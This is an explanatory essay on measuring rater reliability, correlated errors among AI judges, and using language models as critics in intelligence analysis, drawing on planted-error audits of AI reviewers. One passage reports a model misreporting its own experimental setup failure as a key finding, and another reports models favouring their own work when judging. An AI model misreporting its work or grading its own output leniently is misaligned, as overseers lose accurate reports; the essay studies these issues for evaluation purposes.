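An ICC of 1 means every rater gives a report the same score. An ICC of 0 means the score depends entirely on the rater and chance. By a common convention, an ICC below 0.40 is poor, 0.60 to 0.74 is good, and 0.75 or more is excellent.

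The ICC for a single rater was 0.366, so nearly two-thirds of the variation in scores did not come from differences between the reports. The ICC was 0.50 for the average of two raters' scores, 0.61 for three and 0.90 for all fifteen. The researchers therefore recommended at least three raters per report. Dropping the standard on charts and images raised the ICC for three raters to 0.76, almost as much as doubling the number of raters would have.

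The raters had never used the scale before, so experienced reviewers might agree more. But real reports are harder to judge than the ones these raters saw, which might reduce agreement.

### Reliability and validity

A method is reliable if it gives the same score each time, and valid if the score measures the right thing. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilograms too heavy is reliable but not valid.

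Tim van Gelder, a member of the research group behind these experiments, doubts both the reliability and the validity of the ICD 203 rating scale. His main worry about validity is that raters, especially tired ones, may look for superficial signs of good work. It is much easier to check whether a report has a passage separating facts from assumptions than to work out what the report really assumes. Fifteen raters who all looked only for superficial signs would agree closely, and they would give high marks to any report with the right headings.

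The levels of the scale's accuracy standard are "unclear," "conditioned" and "unconditioned." These seem to describe how plainly a report states its judgments, so a clear forecast that turns out wrong could get the top mark. In the experiment, scores on this standard were only weakly related to scores on the others.

Van Gelder has several other objections:

- Some standards combine separate things. A report may describe its sources meticulously and never mention its method, yet it gets one rating for both.
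- Other standards overlap. Much intelligence work is a search for the best explanation, so it is hard to rate the logic of a report apart from its treatment of alternatives.
- Adding up the ratings makes a good chart worth as much as good logic, and a report with terrible logic could still get a high total. Multiplying them would give a report with no charts a zero.
- To judge whether a report covers the right alternatives, the rater has to think them through, which can be as much work as writing the report.

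Validity is difficult to test without an independent measure of how good the reports are. The group tried to test it by comparing ratings on the official scale with its own members' assessments, which used a different method, and found that the two broadly agreed. This is mildly reassuring, but it only shows that two sets of opinions agree.

The official procedure also uses three people, but two of them discuss the report and agree on a joint rating before the third checks it. They may catch more mistakes that way, but they don't produce three independent scores like those the experiment averaged.

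### Why averaging helps people

Suppose one rater is harsh about sourcing and another skims long reports. Their quirks partly cancel out when someone averages their scores, while the quality of the report affects both scores in the same direction. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts the gain from the reliability of a single rater, *r*, and the number of raters, *k*:

reliability of the average = *kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

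If one rater has a reliability of 0.40, the Spearman-Brown formula gives three raters together a reliability of 1.2 ÷ 1.8, or 0.67. In the experiment, where one rater had a reliability of 0.366, the formula predicts 0.54 for two raters, 0.63 for three and 0.90 for fifteen, close to the measured 0.50, 0.61 and 0.90.

The formula treats everything the raters have in common as the quality of the report, so it also counts a mistake they all make as reliability.

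### Why ten runs are not ten raters

Survey statisticians use a similar formula, named after Leslie Kish, to work out how many independent raters a group is worth when its members' errors are correlated:

independent raters = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × correlation between errors)

If the errors of ten runs of one model correlate at 0.8, the runs are worth 10 ÷ 8.2, or about 1.2 independent raters. A hundred runs would be worth just under 1.25, the limit for any number of runs. The 0.8 is an assumption, but a high correlation is plausible when the same model is given the same prompt each time.

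Ratings can agree without being right. Suppose the scores from ten runs of a language model correlate at 0.8. If the runs agree because they all respond to the evidence, the Spearman-Brown formula gives their average a reliability of 0.98. If they agree because they share a mistake, the ten runs are worth only about 1.2 independent raters. The scores could look identical in both cases.

If the director's suspicion softens the same rating in every run of the break-in matrix, the analyst sees no sign of a problem. Statistics designed for human raters can also hide this kind of error. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out that one model with one wording provides no variation between raters, so an error the model repeats throughout a response looks like a feature of the response. The statistics also depend on which responses are scored. In one of the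 paper's examples, a reliability statistic was 0.52, and a scorer that made no errors would have got the same value.

### How often unanimous answers are wrong

In *Unstable Intelligence*, Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT whether research had found each of 719 hypotheses from business journals to be true. They gave each model the same prompt ten times per hypothesis, testing GPT-3.5 in mid-2024 and GPT-5 mini in mid-2025. In several cases the ten answers split five to five, according to Washington State University's *AI gets a D*.

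More worryingly, when GPT-5 mini gave the same answer all ten times, that answer was only slightly more likely to be right than its answers overall. It was wrong 16 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for all answers. Between the two tests, the share of hypotheses that got the same answer all ten times rose from 80 to 87 percent, but the share that got ten wrong answers stayed at 13.9 percent.

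Much of the agreement between ratings comes from a shared bias. GPT-5 mini called nearly every hypothesis true, so it was right about only 16.4 percent of those that research had not supported. Its overall accuracy was 80 percent, which means that at most 24 percent of the hypotheses were unsupported. A program that always answered "true" would therefore have been perfectly consistent and scored at least 76 percent.

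Both were free models and are now old. Ding (2026, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*) tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, which are slightly older than GPT-5 mini, and some newer Claude models on graduate-level science questions with four possible answers. The GPT-4.1 models answered each question 50 times per trial and the Claude models ten times. In the table, the first two models' runs "agreed" if all ten answers matched, and the other models' runs "agreed" if at least 80 percent did.

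| Model | Wrong overall | Wrong when its runs agreed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (mid-2024) | 24% | 17% |
| GPT-5 mini (mid-2025) | 20% | 16% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 48% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42% | 36% |

Agreement was a useful sign that an answer was right for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but a poor one for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-4.1. Opus reached 80 percent agreement on 88 percent of the questions, so agreement did little to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. The Claude models answered only 48 questions, and Ding suspects that a few of the official answers are wrong, so the pattern deserves more weight than the exact figures.

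Ding also shuffled the order of the four options. GPT-4.1 mini kept the same majority answer under every order in only 35 percent of cases, and GPT-4.1 in 56 percent. Some of the apparent confidence came from the models favoring or avoiding certain positions. An analyst could, with little extra effort, check an ACH matrix for this bias by changing the order of the hypotheses between runs.

Repeating a rating reduces random error, up to a point. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a model judged the same items 50 times each, and the gain from repetition leveled off after about 20 judgments.

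### When agents choose similar analyses

Models vary more when they have to plan and carry out a long task. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) tested 15 models and found that two years of rapid progress in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. Much more accurate models still gave different results when someone repeated or rephrased the prompt. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found that two agents given the same task and data could reach different conclusions.

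Variation of this kind might seem to solve the problem of shared error, since runs that take different routes are less likely to repeat one mistake. The study of immigration and social policy by Alizadeh and colleagues shows how different the routes were. The researchers recorded 174 possible decisions in each statistical analysis, such as which countries to include, and measured the overlap between every two analyses:

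similarity = decisions both analyses made ÷ decisions at least one of them made

Two analyses by Codex typically had a similarity of 0.70, compared with about 0.45 for two by human teams or two by Claude Code. So Claude Code's analyses were as varied as the human teams', and Codex's were much less varied. Claude Code and Codex resembled each other (0.55) more than either resembled the human teams (0.38 and 0.45). Using one agent to check the other would therefore have brought in fewer new ideas than asking another human team.

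About a third of the analyses in each group exactly matched another analysis. The largest set of identical analyses contained 18 from Claude Code, 17 from Codex and 3 from people. The matching human analyses came from separate teams that happened to make the same choices. The agents' matching analyses were mostly repeated checks on one preferred version, so their agreement adds much less support.

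The agents also tended to omit the same countries. A quarter of the human teams included Eastern European countries, compared with 10 percent of Claude Code's runs and 5 percent of Codex's. Half of Claude Code's runs used only the 13 countries from the original study. An analyst who compared the agents' results only with each other would probably have missed what a wider sample showed.

A director can create more variety by assigning personas or switching models. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) describes the spread of results in one such experiment, *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), as comparable to that among human analysts. In that experiment, changing the persona or the model systematically shifted the conclusions, even among analyses that passed a review. A director who chooses the personas can therefore steer most of the results toward a particular conclusion.

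### When every score is high

Raters also seem to agree when they give nearly everything the same score. In HypoArena, the judge model compared hypotheses in pairs and also scored each model's answers separately from 1 to 5. Zhong and colleagues report that 95 to 98 percent of these scores in the scientific fields were 4 or higher. In every field, the best and worst models' average scores differed by less than one point, although the pairwise comparisons clearly separated the same models.

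Two raters who each gave at least a 4 to a random 96 percent of answers, without reading any of them, would agree 92 percent of the time on whether an answer deserved at least a 4 (0.96 × 0.96 + 0.04 × 0.04). An agency that reports simple percentages of agreement could mistake this way of rating for a reliable one. The ICC would be close to zero, because hardly any of the variation in ratings would come from differences between the answers.

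If a model rates the plausibility of four scenarios at 4.4, 4.3, 4.3 and 4.1, their ranking depends on tenths of a point. Ten runs could all stay within half a point of those scores and still put the scenarios in a different order each time. Even in HypoArena, with hundreds of cases to average over, the scores and the comparisons agreed on the order of only 76 to 91 percent of model pairs, depending on the field.

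Zhong and colleagues think judges find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to commit to a low score. A director could therefore have the model compare the scenarios two at a time. Four scenarios make six pairs, or twelve comparisons if each pair is shown in both orders. But a forced choice can produce a difference where there is none, which *The Coin Flip Judge?* identifies as a separate failure. The model should be free to call a tie, as it was in HypoArena. Asking for probabilities that add up to 100 percent also helps, since four scenarios can't all be likely.

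### Checking a model against ICD 203

In a research question published by Air University, the intelligence staff of the US Air Force's 55th Wing asks how to verify that a model's reports meet ICD 203's standards of objectivity, independence from political considerations and traceability to sources. *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, which sets out the question, notes that identical inputs can produce different outputs and that models may invent sources. It says nobody would trust a human analyst who behaved this way.

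Traceability is the easiest of the three to check. A reviewer can see whether each source exists and supports the sentence that cites it, without asking for anyone else's opinion.

A single report can't show whether a model is objective and politically independent. A consistent model may not be either, since it could return the same slanted report every time and still resolve the Air Force's complaint about varying outputs. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) distinguishes between how a model judges a fixed input and whether its judgment responds properly when the input changes, and improving one doesn't fix the other. Consistency between runs and agreement with people both describe only how it judges a fixed input.

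Rerunning an ACH matrix under different framings tests whether the ratings stay the same when only the director's stated suspicion changes. A model that put −1 in every cell would pass this test, so a second test should check that the ratings change when the evidence does. For example, if someone edits the break-in file so that the intruders kept quiet instead of announcing the break-in online, the third row should no longer count heavily against a foreign service.

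An older proposal, the *Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation* (2021), adapts all nine ICD 203 standards to AI systems and rates each from 0 to 3. It gives reviewers a sensible list of things to ask about, but a single reviewer's ratings would probably be no more consistent than those of the single raters in the experiment. If the model that wrote the report also rates it, the ratings may be biased, since Ding cites evidence that models favor their own writing.

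### How much independence other raters add

Instead of relying on ten identical runs, an agency can use several models, vary the prompts and include human raters. Each of these helps, though the first two help less than one might expect.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as right if most of 100 people had chosen it. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so by Kish's formula the nine were equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent raters. Adding more models like these could not raise that above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time. If they had been independent and equally accurate, about 0.02 percent of their unanimous answers would have been wrong.

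Even on the questions where at least 80 percent of people agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.7 independent raters. Errors on those questions are less likely to be mere differences of opinion with the human majority.

Choosing models from different companies makes their errors less similar without removing many of the shared ones. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why. If two models each accept a share *p* of false claims, the share that both accept is:

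shared errors = *p*² + correlation × *p*(1 − *p*)

Suppose two models each accept 20 percent of false claims. If the correlation between their errors is 0.36, both accept 9.8 percent of those claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces that share to 8.2 percent, while keeping the correlation at 0.36 and lowering each model's error rate to 15 percent reduces it to 6.8 percent. Gorbett and colleagues read the judgments of 15 open-weight models from their internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another way of reading the same activity, shared errors rose slightly.

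Using a more accurate model usually helps more than using a more varied panel. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5 percent of the time. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. But an agency has to know which model is best. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes.

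Using several models may still help an analyst list hypotheses. For 98.4 percent of the legal questions, at least one of the 15 models gave the right answer. Some of those answers must have been lucky guesses, since 15 models have many chances to pick the right option from a few. But an analyst who collects every model's suggestions needs only one model to suggest the activists, whereas a majority vote would discard them.

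There is less evidence on varied prompts. When Kohli reworded the prompt or reversed the order of the labels, the nine models together were still worth about 2.2 raters. Asking them to reason step by step lowered the figure to 1.9. But all nine models got the same new wording in each test, so the results don't show what happens when one model's runs use different wordings. Varying the prompt is probably more useful for finding a mistake, as in the reruns suggested for the break-in, than for reducing its effect by averaging.

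Gorbett and colleagues suggest another check that needs no known answers: asking about a claim and its opposite separately. In the break-in case, an analyst could ask in one session whether an online announcement is more typical of a gang than of a foreign service, and in another session ask the reverse. If the model answers yes both times, at least one answer must be wrong. This kind of check caught between 30 and 78 percent of the shared errors in models' written answers. It can't catch the rest, where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

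Human raters seem to add the most independent judgment. Kohli estimates that comparable human panels are equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent raters on three sets of questions, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the models. The comparison favors people because it treats the majority human answer as correct, so a mistake that most people share would not be counted as a mistake. Kohli leaves open how well a mixed panel of people and models would do.

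Adding a human analyst can help more than running the model again. If a model's errors correlate at 0.8 between runs, a tenth run adds less than a hundredth of an independent rater. An analyst whose errors are unrelated to the model's could add almost a whole one, if the analyst rates the evidence before seeing the model's ratings. Analysts who share a background and assumptions are less independent than that. In 2002, most US intelligence agencies wrongly agreed that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons.

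## Can a model give independent dissent?

Averaging ratings can't correct a mistake that everyone makes, so someone has to argue against the shared view. Agencies use devil's advocacy and analytic red-teaming for this. They want objections the team would not have found on its own, from someone who is free to press them. An analyst who depends on the director for promotion may see a flaw and keep quiet.

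A model has no such reason to keep quiet. But a director who tells a model to disagree will get disagreement whether or not the analysis is wrong, and research on human groups suggests that dissent on request works less well than sincere dissent.

### Assigned and sincere dissent

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues compared people who really disagreed with a group and people assigned to disagree. Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018) describes one of the experiments. Each participant considered how much compensation to award in a case and learned that two other members also favored a low amount. Another member, B, either agreed with them or argued for a high amount. B's dissent was either a real opinion or a role the experimenter had assigned, and the researchers scripted the same arguments for both cases.

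Participants then listed their thoughts. The devil's advocate mostly prompted them to think of more support for the view they already held rather than explore other possibilities. A team could therefore become more confident after such a challenge without having tested its answer.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tested whether a devil's advocate's real beliefs matter. Some participants knew that the advocate agreed with the assigned position, some knew that the advocate disagreed with it, and some did not know. A sincere dissenter led to more and better solutions than any of these advocates. An argument therefore seems less effective when it has been assigned, even if the speaker believes it. Nemeth explains in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* that real disagreement stimulates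 other people's thinking, and that nobody can properly argue with someone who is pretending.

These experiments are about how listeners react to dissent. With a model, it also matters what the dissent reveals. In the border example, a model told to argue that no attack is coming will produce an argument even if the attack is an hour away. If the model instead gets only the evidence and a neutral question in a new session, and concludes that an exercise is more likely, the director has learned something, because the model could have agreed. This is probably as close as a model comes to sincere dissent, whether or not it believes anything.

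### Models in group decisions

A model can argue any side on request, so a team can hear the case for a criminal gang, then a dismissed employee, then activists. Models are also cheap to use. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) paid about 30 cents per paper for reviews by GPT-5.5.

Even poor objections might help. Nemeth says a single challenger frees others to disagree with the majority, even if the challenger is wrong. Interviews in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) give this some support. After a discussion with a model as devil's advocate, one junior member said, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion." Another saw little point in the extra effort if the group would reach the same decision anyway. Neither comment shows whether the decisions improved.

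An earlier experiment, by Chiang and colleagues in 2024, did look at decisions. Groups received a recommendation from an AI system, and a language model then argued against either that recommendation or the group's majority view. The researchers found some evidence that groups relied on the AI more appropriately when the language model challenged the AI's recommendation. If that carries over to ACH, a critic may be most useful for challenging a matrix that another model has drafted.

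The model can also express a doubt that someone in the group already has. *Amplifying Minority Voices* (2025) proposes a system that does this. The dissent is then sincere, though the group hears it from the model.

A more serious limit is that the director, or whoever built the tool, writes the critic's brief. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), groups had to choose the best applicant. The prompt told the devil's advocate to name the current consensus, pick a rival candidate and give strong reasons for that candidate in no more than 75 words. It also told the model not to judge which attributes were important. These instructions may suit an experiment, but they prevent the critic from objecting that the group cares too much about the wrong attribute, or that nobody on the list is suitable. In the break-in case, a similar brief would let the critic argue for the gang but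 not object that the activists are missing.

Letting a model choose its own criticisms may not be enough to produce independent dissent either. In the Lawfare trial, ChatGPT was free to attack the assessment of Iran but responded with a request for a clearer timeline.

### Planting a known flaw

A director can test how informative a critic's objections are by planting a known flaw in some analyses and leaving others sound. The director then measures the share of flawed analyses that draw a serious objection from the critic, and the share of sound ones that do. By Bayes' rule, a serious objection multiplies the odds that an analysis is flawed by the first share divided by the second.

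Suppose half of a team's analyses are flawed. If a critic objects to 90 percent of the flawed ones and 75 percent of the sound ones, an objection raises the probability of a flaw from 50 percent to only 55 percent. A critic that objects to 70 percent of the flawed ones and 10 percent of the sound ones finds fewer flaws, but its objection raises the probability to 88 percent.

The same reasoning applies when a critic passes an analysis. The better critic passes 30 percent of flawed analyses and 90 percent of sound ones, so a pass lowers the probability of a flaw from 50 percent to 25 percent. But if a critic never notices missing hypotheses, a pass gives the director no evidence about whether any are missing.

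Several teams have planted errors in scientific papers, which are a reasonable stand-in for intelligence reports because both base their conclusions on cited evidence. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers by changing or deleting text. GPT-5.5 found 71, the most of any system, and a commercial reviewing tool found the fewest, 30. Together, the systems found 93.

The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the disclosures about preregistration and a statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged their absence. A missing hypothesis is also an omission, so this is a bad sign for a critic that is supposed to notice that the activists were left out.

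Litvak did not measure false alarms. With reasoning turned off, GPT-5.5 made 704 comments, about 70 per paper, and found 66 of the planted errors. Some of the other comments were probably right, since the original papers had their own faults, but a critic will find many errors just by commenting on everything.

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, came closer to the full test. They planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning, then had AI reviewers assess both the altered papers and clean copies. The errors ranged from a slightly altered number to a cited finding reported as its opposite. Some reviewers got a one-sentence request for a referee report, while others got 978 lines of instructions on what to check.

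| Reviewer | Astrophysics, short prompt | Astrophysics, long prompt | Machine learning, short prompt | Machine learning, long prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% | 63.9% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% | 43.9% | 72.2% |
| Claude Code (Opus 4.7 with tools) | 28.8% | 61.0% | 34.4% | 73.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% | 11.1% | 51.1% |

With the short prompt, which resembles what a busy director might type, most of these systems missed more than half of the errors. Telling them what to check helped much more than giving them the role of referee.

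In the astrophysics runs, Claude Code could have looked up the cited papers but never did. Zubeldia and colleagues' own system, Skepthical, was required to read them. It found 47 percent of the false citations, compared with 27 percent for Claude Code with the long prompt. In machine learning, where the models seemed to have already learned the literature, the reading requirement made no clear difference. An intelligence agency's models can't have already learned its classified reports, so any model that critiques its analysis should be required to read them.

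Most systems rarely raised clearly false objections. On the clean astrophysics papers, fewer than 9 percent of objections were clearly false for all but two small open models. Objections about mathematics were much less reliable. In machine learning, 67 percent of the stronger systems' mathematical objections were false.

These figures are shares of objections, but a director needs to know what share of sound analyses draw an objection. Skepthical raised 106 objections to the 15 astrophysics papers that nobody had tampered with, about seven per paper, and only about three of the 106 were clearly false. At least 12 of the papers therefore drew no clearly false objection, but a director would still have to work out which of the several objections to a typical paper could change its conclusion. The false alarm figures are also less certain than the detection figures, because the models that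 judged whether a general objection was valid often disagreed.

Both studies mostly planted errors that a reviewer can point to. A softened rating is harder to catch because the reason for it may sound sensible. Models did worse on older tests of deeper flaws. In *FLAWS* (2025), the planted errors undermined a paper's main claims, and the best of five models, GPT-5, located 39 percent of them when it could name ten suspect passages. Dycke and Gurevych found in 2025 that automatic reviewers failed to detect faulty reasoning in papers. Newer models may do better, but these results are consistent with the worry that a model critic will pick at details and leave the central assumption unchallenged.

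No published study appears to have run this test on an ACH matrix. An agency could do so by making four copies of each matrix from its old cases, then softening two ratings in one copy, deleting a row from another, removing a hypothesis from the third and leaving the fourth unchanged. It should report results for each flaw separately, since a high average could hide a complete failure to notice missing hypotheses. *Tampered ML* (2026) offers a useful variation, in which a model must choose the sounder of two nearly identical experiment designs. This tests whether the model understands why the change matters, since objecting to everything doesn't help it choose correctly.

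### When the critic wrote the draft

The model that drafted the analysis is the easiest critic to use, but even the best models' work needs a demanding critic. Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the group's standard for employees.

A model can misread its own mistake. In an earlier round of tests described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), GPT-6 Astra left the models it was testing too little room to respond, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. A critic that accepted this reading would have praised the result instead of questioning the setup.

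Models also tend to favor their own work, though the strength of this preference varies. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five of six models favored their own answers. In another study, the exception, Claude Haiku 4.5, had strongly favored its own programming answers but not its medical ones. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and Llama judges favored smaller models from their own families by 3.8 and 2.6 percentage points, respectively, while a Qwen judge was biased against its own family by 2.8 points.

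Some of this self-preference could be good judgment, since a strong model's answer may be the best one. But *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) cites evidence that the bias remains after researchers account for quality. Models may also favor familiar text, or write in the style they rate highly. A comment on *llm evaluators recognize and favor their own generations* suggests a simpler cause, which is that a model has to work out its own answer to compare with the one it is grading, and two sessions of the same model are likely to agree. That explanation is the most worrying for an analyst, because the critic would then miss a flaw for the same reason the author made it.

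Telling the critic who wrote the draft can add bias to its review. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that verdicts were biased in both directions when labels marked a text as the judge's own or another's, so a director should remove such labels.

More specific questions may also help. Zubeldia and colleagues used models to judge whether each review had found the planted errors, and these judges did not favor reviews by models from their own companies. The judges had a list of the errors to check against, which left little room for subjective judgment. A director could similarly ask whether each source supports its rating, rather than whether the matrix is good.

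### A critic from another developer

Litvak's results support using critics from several developers. Running the same model three times found no additional errors, but pooling the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google raised the total from 71 to 91. The gain is larger than the models' correlated errors in rating tasks might suggest, because a team that collects objections needs only one model to notice a flaw.

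Choosing a reviewing model from a different developer is not enough by itself. In Zubeldia and colleagues' astrophysics test, a team that switched from GPT-5.5 to Gemini 3.1 Pro for independence would have found 12 percent of the errors instead of 60 percent with the short prompt. The models had not written those papers, so the test doesn't show how much worse GPT-5.5 would have done on its own draft. GPT-5.5 would have to do dramatically worse there for the switch to help. An agency should therefore first test the candidate models on planted flaws, including flaws in drafts by the model it uses.

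The critic can also review the reasons behind a judgment. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) has one model check another's written reasoning for biases such as deference to authority or to the majority. In ACH, the critic could check the reason for each rating this way, but it would need a separate instruction to look for hypotheses that have no ratings.

Pooling the objections of several critics also pools their false alarms. The eleven systems that Litvak lists made 3,641 comments on ten papers, or about 364 per paper, many of them presumably duplicates. An analyst with a report due the same day could not read that many. Software could set aside objections that would not change the ranking of hypotheses, but it can't do that for objections that a hypothesis is missing, so the analyst should read those first.
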